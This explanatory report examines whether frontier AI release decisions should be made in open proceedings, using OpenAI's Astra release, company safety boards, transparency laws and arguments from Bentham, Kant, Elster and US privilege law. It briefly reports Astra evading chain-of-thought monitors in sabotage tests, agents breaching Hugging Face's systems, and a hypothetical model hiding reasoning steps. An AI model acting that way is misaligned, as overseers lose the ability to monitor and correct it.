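# Should decisions to release frontier AI models be made in open proceedings?

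## Who decides on the release of a frontier AI model, and what the public can see

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models write software, answer research questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities can help a criminal break into a hospital's network, and a model can also do damage that nobody asked it to do. Before a company offers a new model to customers, someone therefore has to judge whether it is safe enough. In this release decision, the company can choose to deploy the model, delay it, limit who may use it, or withhold it.

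Very few people take part in deciding whether to release a frontier AI model. At the largest developers, senior staff review the test results and advise one or more executives, who decide. US officials have also tested some models before release since 2024, and in 2026 the government set up a new framework for these reviews but has not published its terms. The deliberations are almost always private, although their results affect many people who never chose to use the model. Courts, legislatures, drug regulators and central banks also make decisions that greatly affect outsiders, and each has had to settle how much of its deliberation those outsiders may watch or read, which AI companies have barely begun to do.

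### The release of Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents running a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it tightened security. The pause also delayed some of the training of Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the break-in.

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded safety testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. Critical is the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.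 A model's cyber capabilities are critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced its conclusion on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Company experts had tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its first model to get that rating, and on the same page judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get a model to ignore its restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted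 off-limits systems in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages on September 3. A limited set of organizations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get it within days, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to its full hacking abilities. That group included the US government, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI declined to name the organizations in it.

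Within the month, OpenAI also scrapped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the decision but objected to a private company making it.

### Who decides

*Path to Astra* uses "we" throughout and doesn't identify who made these decisions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the procedure. In May 2026, OpenAI referred readers to that procedure again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about its legal duties. By August, it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

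Under the 2025 procedure, staff test the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards against severe harm, they also write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause that harm, how well each safeguard works, and how much risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose alternatives. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

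Companies have different names for such committees, so this report uses "safety board" for any body inside an AI company that advises on or makes release decisions on safety grounds. On paper, OpenAI's advisory group has little independence. The executives it advises appoint its members to one-year terms. They also appoint its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The executives may also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework.

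The board of directors has more power, because it can reverse management's decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, oversees major model releases (OpenAI, 2025) and can demand reports and review decisions. The framework does not require OpenAI to tell the public when the board overrules management, or when management goes against its advisers.

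Outsiders also struggle to find out who prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its release procedure. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the release decision together. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision, the internal report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The policy gave neither body an explicit veto over a release. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and added a new kind of public document, the Risk Report.

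Google DeepMind relies on committees to make release decisions. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The company has named several councils that might do this, some inside Google DeepMind and one in the wider Google group. It has not said which council prevails if they disagree, or what role the board of Alphabet, the parent company, would play.

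At Microsoft, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Under the company's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff send them the test results with a recommendation. Staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft refers in general terms to internal audit and board oversight. Of the four companies, only OpenAI explicitly states in its framework that the board can reverse a release decision.

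### What reaches the public

The safety frameworks are public and describe how each company intends to decide on releases. At launch, the company usually also publishes a system card, a long report on the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports on the overall risk from its models. Companies also report some incidents, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has a dedicated section on incident response and disclosure. None of the four companies routinely publishes its safety board's minutes, votes, dissents or rejected options.

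In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision" for major deployments, along with any other decisive context, though it may redact or summarize to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good place to check that promise because Astra was the first model OpenAI released that it had rated Critical.

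The card gives plenty of reasoning about how dangerous Astra is. OpenAI lists its thresholds next to the model's scores and admits where a threshold is uncertain. For three new biology tests, it says the threshold was difficult to choose and that it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI also includes evidence that could count against its own Critical rating. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

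The card has much less detail on how the company decided to launch based on this evidence. OpenAI describes the card's account of safeguards as a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report, which has further details that might help attackers. It adds that the internal report informed the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. This confirms that the company followed its procedure, but the statement includes no vote, objection or condition. Read strictly, it leaves open whether the group recommended release at all.

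One of Astra's safeguards is a system that monitors the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that this monitoring had become less dependable. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI said that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. A company that only wanted to reassure people would have left out the decline in monitoring. But readers of the overview do not learn how much weight the decision-makers gave it, whether anyone argued for a longer delay, or what result would have stopped the launch.

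Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard." *Path to Astra* describes the pauses in training and the new safeguards in some detail but does not set out the standard, so outsiders cannot check whether the safeguards meet it.

OpenAI also revised the card after the launch. On September 9 it expanded the discussion of what its alignment tests could establish, adding that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings. The change log does not show whether the people who approved the release had considered that caveat.

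A decision to withhold a model can leave even less of a public record. OpenAI's promise covers major deployments, so the framework didn't require it to explain publicly why it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. What outsiders know of the reasons comes from Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. The framework does require a public statement in one other situation. OpenAI must say so if it lowers its safeguards because a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them.

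### What the law requires

The law now requires some of this publication. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's amended RAISE Act has a similar design but was not yet in force in late 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Signatories, including all four of these companies, use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act against general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

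| Rule | What the public gets | What goes only to authorities |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | A safety framework; a transparency report with each new frontier model, including summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played | Summaries of the risk from models in internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents, within 15 days |
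| RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | A framework and transparency reports, much as in California | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework and model reports; serious incidents |

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a description of how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. It can meet this requirement without explaining any particular decision. Companies may also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years. California's public records law does not cover the incident reports and internal-use summaries that companies send to the state.

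The EU code requires signatories to tell the regulator more about the decision itself. Their model reports must justify accepting a model's risks, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how the company decided to go ahead. On the first two points, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework similarly commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might change that judgment, taking account of the advisory group's recommendations. EU officials may therefore read a fuller explanation than customers do. None of the three sets of rules requires a company to publish minutes, votes, dissents or rejected options.

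### Five degrees of openness

"Transparency" is too loose a word for comparing these arrangements with those of a court or a central bank. A scale with five degrees is more useful:

1. The decision alone: outsiders learn what the decision-makers chose, without an explanation.
2. Published reasons: the decision-makers release a written explanation, without the discussion that led to it.
3. A record released after a lag: outsiders can read minutes or a transcript, but only some weeks, months or years after the meeting.
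4. Live observation: outsiders can watch the discussion as it happens, without taking part.
5. Public participation: outsiders can submit evidence, ask questions or speak before the decision, which still belongs to the decision-makers.

The scale measures access to the decision, regardless of how much technical information a company releases. Even a system card of several hundred pages counts at most as published reasons. An institution can also allow different degrees of access at different stages, for instance by hearing evidence in public and then deliberating in private.

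OpenAI's release of Astra falls between publishing only the decision and publishing the reasons for it. The company explained at length why it considered the model dangerous and which safeguards it had built, but said little about how the danger was weighed against the safeguards. Anthropic comes closer to publishing its reasons, because in its Risk Reports it argues from the evidence to an overall judgment of risk. Google DeepMind's model cards and safety reports are closer to OpenAI's practice. Microsoft is harder to place, since many of the frontier models it offers come from other developers, including OpenAI.

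No company in this group has reached the third degree. Consulting experts is not the same as public participation. While preparing for more dangerous biological capabilities, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, but the company chose the guests, and the workshop covered threats and safeguards, not whether to launch Astra. Outside assessors such as Irregular add to the evidence behind a decision, but they do not open the discussion to anyone else.

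Companies will probably keep more written safety records in future. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already commits it to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of a recommendation. The company could release those records after a delay with little extra paperwork. It has not disclosed whether they record who disagreed.

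## The case for deciding in public

When a company writes its own account of a release decision, it chooses what to leave out. Supporters of open proceedings want outsiders to watch the decision itself, or at least to read its full record. In the late 18th century, the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and Immanuel Kant put the arguments for this kind of openness into forms that people still use.

### Bentham's open doors

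The English legal reformer Jeremy Bentham set out part of his case for publicity in a plan for a prison. *Panopticon, or, the Inspection-House*, a series of letters that appeared in 1791, describes a circular building where one inspector at the center could see into every cell. Bentham thought this was the next best thing to constant inspection, because prisoners could not tell when the inspector was looking and would have to assume that he might be watching at any moment.

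The inspector could watch his own staff in the same way, and Bentham wanted the public to watch the inspector. He wanted the doors open to anyone who was curious, whatever their reasons for coming, and called these visitors "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world." They would help a superintendent who did his duty and could testify against one who did not. He thought that, "without very special reasons to the contrary," all public establishments should open their doors in this way. He wrote that the only people who object to publicity are "those whose motives for objection afford the strongest reasons for it."

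Bentham applied the same idea to legislatures and to courts, where he thought an audience put the judge on trial along with the accused. In *On Publicity*, he wrote that "secrecy is an instrument of conspiracy" and should not be the system of a regular government. He allowed exceptions, including when publicity would help an enemy. An AI company that withholds the details of a successful jailbreak could appeal to that exception, but it would be harder to apply to a vote or a dissent. Bruno, in *Vigilance and Confidence*, reads Bentham as holding that trust and distrust go together. That fits the prison letters, in which the same visitors support a good superintendent and expose a bad one.

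### Kant's test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed a test that a decision-maker can carry out in private. Actions that affect other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity," in the translation used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity*. A maxim is the principle behind an action. Kant reasoned that if announcing my principle would defeat my purpose or turn everyone against me, that must be because the principle threatens injustice. In one of his examples, a large state wants to annex a small neighbor whose land divides its own. It has to keep this policy secret, or other small states will unite against it.

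A policy of ignoring bad test results whenever a rival is about to launch would clearly fail Kant's publicity test, because no company could announce it. OpenAI's framework openly allows a milder policy of lowering safeguards in response to a rival's release. OpenAI could publish this policy, but that does not make it just. Kant said that his test could only identify injustice, and he recognized that anyone with overwhelming power can be frank about their plans.

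Kant's test also allows a good deal of secrecy. It applies to the principle behind an action and depends on how an ideal, rational public would respond, so it doesn't require real meetings to be open. Kant's examples raise a further problem, because a policy can depend on secrecy without being unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police raid on the mafia, which would fail if the police announced the date. Similarly, a company can tell the public that it monitors its model for misuse by hackers without explaining how to avoid detection.

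The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the same entry, gives a practical reason to go further than Kant. He argues that the best way to get officials to choose policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that the policies will be made public. If executives only have to imagine how the public would react, they can assume the reaction would be sympathetic.

### Four arguments for openness

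The case for opening release decisions combines four arguments. They rest on different premises, and they don't all require the same degree of openness.

Bentham's main argument is that observers deter bad faith. This works only if the decision-makers could gain from a bad decision, if they would behave better when they expected others to find out, and if someone in the audience can recognize a bad decision and penalize them for it. The first condition is easy to accept for AI. A company earns money from a launch and may lose customers if it waits, while much of the damage from a cyberattack carried out with the model could fall on hospitals or banks that never bought it. At OpenAI, the executives who make the final decision also appoint the safety advisers. If they all expected outsiders to read the record, the advisers would have more reason to press objections and the executives would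 have more reason to answer them.

It is less clear that the audience could judge what it saw. A visitor to a prison needs no training to notice that the prisoners are hungry. Someone watching a safety board discuss Astra would have had to judge whether the model refused enough of the requests in its jailbreak tests. That judgment depends on how the testers chose the requests and how much harm could result from the ones the model didn't refuse.

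There is some evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes an assembly of 40 randomly selected US residents who spent eight days discussing high-risk AI and heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists. By the end, nearly all of them said they knew enough to tell someone what AI is and what it does. This is their own assessment, and finding a mistake in a safety case would take much more knowledge. But a few independent security researchers might be enough for deterrence, if journalists reported what they found. The researchers would need to read the test results as well as follow the discussion.

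The second argument is that outsiders can catch mistakes that even honest decision-makers make. This requires that outsiders know something the company does not, that they get the material in time, and that the company is willing to listen. *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), written by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument for publishing safety cases and the documents that describe how a model should behave. It compares such documents to open-source software, which tends to become more secure because more people can look for flaws.

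An outside expert who disagreed with OpenAI about Astra's safeguards had two days to say so before the release began, and the company had already decided. Publishing a draft safety case a few weeks before the decision would have helped that expert more than broadcasting the final meeting live.

The third argument is that people exposed to a risk have a claim to see how someone else accepted it for them. It assumes that anyone who imposes a serious risk on others owes them a justification, including how the risk was weighed against the benefits. People also can't easily opt out of the risk. A hospital can refuse to buy Astra, but it can't stop a criminal from using Astra against it. The claim would hold even if openness never improved any decisions. The Foundation for American Innovation treats knowledge of the goals and principles that powerful models learn to follow as a matter of "basic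 democratic rights."

The public's right to see how a release decision is made supports an early and fairly full record, with dissents included, more than it supports a live broadcast. People who live beside a chemical plant can reasonably demand to know what it stores, what could go wrong and why the owners consider the danger acceptable, but few would say they are entitled to sit in on the managers' meetings. They need accurate information before the danger begins, while they can still object or protect themselves. If a serious objection almost stopped a launch and the published reasons leave it out, the company has not really told people how it accepted the risk.

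The fourth argument is that a public record of one decision helps people hold the company to the same standard in the next. This only works if similar cases come up again, the record is detailed enough to compare them, and someone can demand an explanation for any difference. OpenAI may have applied the same standard when it released GPT-6 Astra and when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders don't know enough about either decision to tell. The record could be published after a short delay, but if the delay lasted several years, it would describe models that the company had long since replaced.

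Bentham's complaint about ordinary prison inspections is a better argument for watching live. Even an inspector who arrived unannounced could visit only one cell at a time, so the staff had time to tidy the others and coach the prisoners. In the prison Bentham designed, the inspector would see everything at once. The same complaint applies to a system card, because the company has time to arrange the evidence before publishing it. Even minutes are edited. Live observers would hear doubts before anyone had decided how to present them, although members who knew the meeting date could also prepare.

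### Room to contest a decision

Someone can watch a decision being made, or even speak beforehand, and still have no power to change it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public therefore needs ways to challenge AI companies, as well as chances to offer its views. They reason that people disagree about what the public interest requires and will keep disagreeing as people find new uses for models. No consultation can settle the matter for good, so people who think a decision was wrong should still be able to challenge it.

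AI companies have mostly offered consultation. Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude, and Meta has tried citizens' assemblies. Cohen and Suzor argue that the company still controls who takes part in such exercises, which questions they consider and whether their answers count. It can leave out whatever would most disrupt its business. A process that aims for consensus can also hide that some people lost the argument or never took part. OpenAI's biology workshop, which did not cover whether to launch Astra, shows that a company can narrow the agenda without bad intent.

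One of Cohen and Suzor's three conditions for real contestability is that people can organize, so that they can pool their money and expertise. Most formal procedures deal with individual complaints, and courts in some places require a concrete injury before they will hear a case. That requirement fits release decisions poorly, because the aim there is to prevent the injury.

Power must also be divided among several bodies that are independent enough to check one another. Cohen and Suzor cite an example from the drug industry, in which a production manager who wants to overrule a quality control manager's adverse finding must get the chief executive's approval. This forces a conversation and makes a particular person responsible. They also want to protect internal watchdogs from arbitrary dismissal, perhaps by having the law require their positions.

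The last condition is access to information the company does not control, for instance through outside audits. Broadcasting a safety board's meetings live would do little to meet this condition, because the board would still be discussing evidence the company had collected.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows why it matters both who holds power and what reasons they give. The nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but pressure from staff and investors soon brought him back. Zhang took this as proof that executives and the technology elite have the final say. Cohen and Suzor put more weight on the board's failure to give clear and specific reasons, which made its decision look arbitrary. A better explanation might not have saved the board, given how many employees were threatening to resign, but without one outsiders had little basis for taking its side.

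For a release decision, contestability might mean that recognized groups receive the safety case before launch, file objections and get a written answer from someone whom the executives cannot easily dismiss. This would slow some launches, and rivals or cranks might abuse it. Cohen and Suzor accept that dividing power slows decisions. They would use objective criteria to decide which groups can take part, and they say that not every decision should be equally open to challenge. Their proposal would be more demanding for a company than livestreaming its meeting, though the meeting itself could stay closed.

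### How much openness the advocates want

Kwon (2025) writes in *Democracy in the Dark* that democracy thrives when decisions are "made in the open, not behind closed doors." Kwon proposes standard model cards, published danger thresholds and more disclosure for riskier systems, rather than the open meetings that the quotation literally implies. Zhang also objects to closed-door decisions, but wants public assemblies to inform government policy and does not ask companies to open their board meetings.

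| Advocate | What outsiders would get | Closest degree of openness |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham | Entry to public establishments, under rules to prevent disturbance | Live observation |
| Kant | Nothing directly; decision-makers must act on principles they could announce | None required |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Notice of major new capabilities, documents on intended behavior, redacted safety cases | Published reasons |
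| Kwon | Model cards, danger thresholds, fuller disclosure for riskier systems | Published reasons |
| Zhang | Randomly selected assemblies that advise on AI policy | Public participation, but in policy and not in each release |
| Cohen and Suzor | A part in making rules and auditing companies, with ways to challenge decisions | Public participation |

Of these advocates, only Bentham clearly defends letting the public watch deliberations as they happen, and he was writing about public institutions. Kwon, Zhang and the Foundation for American Innovation do not ask for this at AI companies, though other campaigners may want it.

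Their restraint may be partly tactical. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends transparency because it has fewer downsides than other regulation and is more likely to win wide support. The two people who wrote its recommendation had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and wanted measures both could accept. Kwon similarly argues that disclosure can protect the public without harming competition, and warns companies that secrecy can bring harsher rules later. Kwon's example is the 2008 financial crisis, when opaque mortgage securities contributed to a crash and lawmakers responded with sweeping reforms. That example supports clearer information about risky products, but it offers little evidence on whether the banks should have held their risk meetings in public.

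The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that companies disclose a major new capability when they first observe it, even if the model is still in development. A government institute could then publish the news without naming the company, which would inform the public well before a launch. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it warned about Astra almost four weeks before the release. Outsiders then knew that a difficult decision was coming, but they had no formal way to take part in it.

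## The case for private deliberation with published reasons

Most of the advocates in the last section would let an AI company keep its safety board's meeting closed if it explained the result. Some political theorists and judges go further and argue that closed meetings lead to better decisions. They would publish the decision, the reasons and the evidence, but let the people deciding talk in private.

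In *Output Transparency vs. Input Transparency*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016) distinguishes what a government produces from how its officials arrived at it. Outputs include regulations, findings about air quality and cost-benefit analyses. Inputs are who said what to whom within government, when, and why. Sunstein wants governments to publish far more of their outputs, because people can use them. He is cautious about inputs, since disclosing them can do a lot of harm and little good. In an example from the Living Library, the text of the US Constitution is an output, while a transcript of the debates that produced it would be an input.

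Test results can be both outputs and inputs. In a reply to Sunstein, the Cato Institute pointed out that data a government collects is an output, but becomes an input when officials use it to decide how to regulate. Similarly, Astra's score on the jailbreak tests is an output of testing and an input to the decision about whether to release the model.

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes transparency in process, which lets outsiders watch the discussion, from transparency in rationale, which gives them the reasons for a decision and the facts behind those reasons. A model's test results are part of the rationale, regardless of who used them or when.

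Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, also argues that people can monitor a representative less if that person already shares their goals and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty. They can instead put their effort into choosing the representative well. This works best when future decisions are unpredictable, hard to monitor and in need of flexibility, which describes release decisions well. But the public doesn't choose the members of a safety board, and a company that earns money from a launch has interests of its own. Mansbridge's argument therefore supports privacy only for a board whose members outsiders have good reason to trust.

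### What an audience costs

The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 agreed to keep their debates secret. James Madison later said that if members had committed themselves publicly, they would have "supposed consistency required them to maintain their ground." *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) contrasts this with the French assembly of 1789, which debated in public. Radical members insisted on roll-call votes, and lists of their opponents circulated in Paris. Many members spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear. The French were also in the middle of a revolution, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of publicity.

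Members of a safety board are unlikely to face an angry crowd, but they can still have reasons to keep quiet. Suppose a week before a launch, a safety researcher has run a sabotage test 400 times. In six runs, the model's written reasoning leaves out a step the model must have taken. The test software may have dropped some text, or the model may be hiding part of its work, and she can't tell which.

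In a closed meeting, the board can learn from a suspicion that a tester raises but can't defend. When she describes the gap in her test, an engineer might recognize a known fault in the software, or admit to having seen the same gap in another test and ignored it. The head of product, who came to argue for the launch, can agree to wait three days while the tester repeats the test.

Each of these is harder to say in public. "Our model may be hiding its reasoning" would make headlines before anyone had checked the software, and a lawyer suing the company might quote it years later. If the software was at fault, the researcher would have embarrassed her employer over nothing. The engineer would look careless, and the head of product would look like the loser of an argument. According to Pitseys's *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, a negotiator's supporters tend to see a public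 concession the same way. All three would be safer saying nothing until they had better evidence, and by then the model might be on sale.

In open proceedings, the board loses the worries that the researcher is less sure about. Let *p* be the probability that her worry is justified, *b* what she gains by raising a real problem, and *c* what she loses by raising a false alarm. Speaking up is worthwhile for her if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). If *b* is nine times *c*, she will raise anything she thinks is more than 10% likely. If an audience multiplies her loss from a false alarm by nine and changes nothing else, she will wait until she is more than 50% sure. The board would want to hear about a 2% chance of a danger that could kill thousands of people.

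However, an audience may also raise *b*. A researcher who publicly points out a real flaw gets credit, and a colleague who kept quiet about it has to explain why. The argument for privacy holds only if an audience raises the penalty for false alarms by more than it raises the reward for being right, and we can't determine that from algebra. Economists have looked for an answer in central bank transcripts.

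John Stuart Mill thought that pressure from an audience was good for dissenters because having to defend themselves "obliges them to have sure ground of their own" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). That is a sensible requirement for someone casting a final vote, but a poor one for a researcher who has no sure ground yet and needs her colleagues' help to find out whether there is any.

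Pitseys saw the benefits of privacy as a political adviser in the talks on reforming the Belgian state, which left the country without a federal government for more than 500 days in 2010 and 2011. He reports that the negotiators had to try out borderline readings of the constitution and speak crudely about what each party wanted in order to find common ground. They assumed that everyone would delete a proposal after reading it. A safety board could also let its members suggest bad ideas in private, but it should keep the test results and any objections.

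An audience can also affect the quality of the arguments people make. In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), the political theorist Simone Chambers accepts that publicity pushes speakers to give reasons that serve the public. But she warns that it can also lead them to give shallow, badly argued reasons or appeal to the worst instincts their listeners share, which she calls plebiscitary reason. On a televised safety board, a member might talk about protecting children from hackers, which everyone supports, and avoid the duller question of whether 400 runs were enough.

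### The deliberative process privilege

US law already separates discussion from reasons in roughly this way. The deliberative process privilege lets government agencies withhold records of advice and opinions given before a decision, including from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. It generally doesn't cover facts separable from the advice. Under the Act, it also doesn't cover records that were at least 25 years old when requested.

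Courts accept the privilege because they think officials will give worse advice if they expect the public to read it. The best-known statement of this reasoning is in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), in which a prosecutor sought tapes of President Nixon's conversations for the Watergate criminal case. That case concerned a separate privilege for presidents, but courts apply its reasoning to agencies too. The Supreme Court said that people who expect their remarks to become public may "temper candor with a concern for appearances," citing human experience but no data. It still ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes, and it doubted that advisers would hold back because of the small chance that their conversations would be needed in a criminal case. On that reasoning, routine publication threatens candor much more than an occasional, well-justified demand for the record.

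The US Department of Justice credits two Supreme Court cases from 1975 with clarifying the limits of the privilege. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co*, the retailer wanted memos in which the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board told regional staff whether to file complaints about unfair labor practices. The Court required the agency to disclose memos that decided against a complaint, because they ended the matter and so counted as final opinions. The agency could withhold memos that approved a complaint, because the Board still had to decide those cases.

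The Court reasoned that publishing the explanation of a finished decision can't harm the discussion that led to it, as long as that discussion stays private. It also thought the public had a strong interest in the reasons an agency had acted on, which it called the agency's "working law," and little interest in the reasons for policies the agency had rejected. The closest thing to working law in a release decision is the standard that safeguards have to meet. Under this approach, OpenAI would have to publish its "Critical standard" for Astra, even if the advisory group's entire discussion stayed secret.

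The other case, *Renegotiation Board v. Grumman*, concerned reports advising a federal board on whether military contractors had made excessive profits. The US Supreme Court let the government withhold the reports because only the full board could decide, and because the board could agree with a report's conclusion without adopting its reasoning. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also advises, while the executives decide. Even if the company published the group's advice in full, outsiders would still need the executives to give their own reasons.

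The deliberative process privilege covers government records, so it could protect officials' advice about a model but not a company's internal deliberations. Companies don't need it, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to them. An agency that withholds its deliberations normally has to disclose its final opinions, and a judge can check whether the privilege covers what it withheld. An AI company can keep its deliberations private without having to explain its final decision or submit to that review.

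### Reasons written afterwards

The main objection to relying on published reasons is that a company can write them after making the decision on other grounds. Executives might decide to launch because a rival is about to, then ask their staff to write up the evidence that the model is safe. The explanation could be entirely true and still hide why the company acted.

People who want privacy may also have selfish reasons for it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that concerns about trade secrets and about people gaming an algorithm, often used to justify keeping it secret, can hide self-serving behavior by decision-makers. An appeal to candor could hide such behavior too. Pitseys accepts that publicity can harm a discussion but thinks negotiators can't be left to judge whether secrecy would improve it.

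AI has made it easier to write a convincing explanation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. An AI-generated one can look coherent even if no one at the company understands it.

One reply is to publish dissents. A safety board member who opposed the launch could explain why alongside the official reasons, and the company would then have to address the objection in those reasons. The company would publish only the member's final position, so the researcher could still raise half-formed worries in the meeting. But a member whose job depends on the executives may not want to sign a dissent. Bentham described an 18th-century Polish council that held an open vote and then a secret one on the same question.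 A safety board could do the same and publish both totals. If two members supported the launch openly and opposed it in secret, readers would know that something was missing from the published reasons.

Another reply is to name the people who made the decision. Barrett and colleagues propose that a decision-maker write a personal statement saying, with evidence, that they understand the system and the safety argument well enough to decide. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. If they felt uneasy, they would look for flaws in the argument. An executive who knew about the six strange test runs would have to list them or sign a statement that left them out. The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company and devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken the tests yet.

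The strongest check is to have an outside assessor read the minutes in confidence and confirm that the board discussed the published reasons before it decided, and that the explanation doesn't omit a serious objection. This might make members slightly more careful about what they say, though a single confidential reader should inhibit them much less than the public would. The assessor would detect a reason that first appeared after the decision, but not a decision that executives had already made by phone before holding a formal meeting to produce the minutes.

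### What an audience can improve

Elster, who provides some of the best arguments for closed meetings, also gives a reason to distrust them. Without an audience, people have less need to present their proposals as good for everyone, so they tend to stop arguing and start bargaining. In Elster's terms, arguing means trying to persuade others that a claim is right, while bargaining relies on threats and promises. The secret debates in Philadelphia included some excellent discussion, but they also produced a hard bargain between the slave states and the trading states that harmed people who had no delegates. On a safety board, the head of product might similarly promise the safety team more computing power next year if it doesn't object to this launch.

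An audience makes such offers difficult. Selfish speakers who want to persuade the public have to find a public-spirited argument, even if they don't believe it. They then have to stick to it or look like opportunists, and some may come to believe what they keep saying. Elster calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy." A head of product who can't mention revenue might argue that hospitals need the model to find flaws in their own software. If a delay would make hospitals safer next time, others can hold the company to that argument.

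The evidence for this effect is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Daniel Naurin on industry lobbyists in the European Union. They already appealed to the common good in private and, if anything, became more openly self-interested in public. Hypocrisy is also harmful on a safety board. If executives want to launch because a rival is about to, the safety staff are better off hearing that directly than having to infer it from a speech about public benefits.

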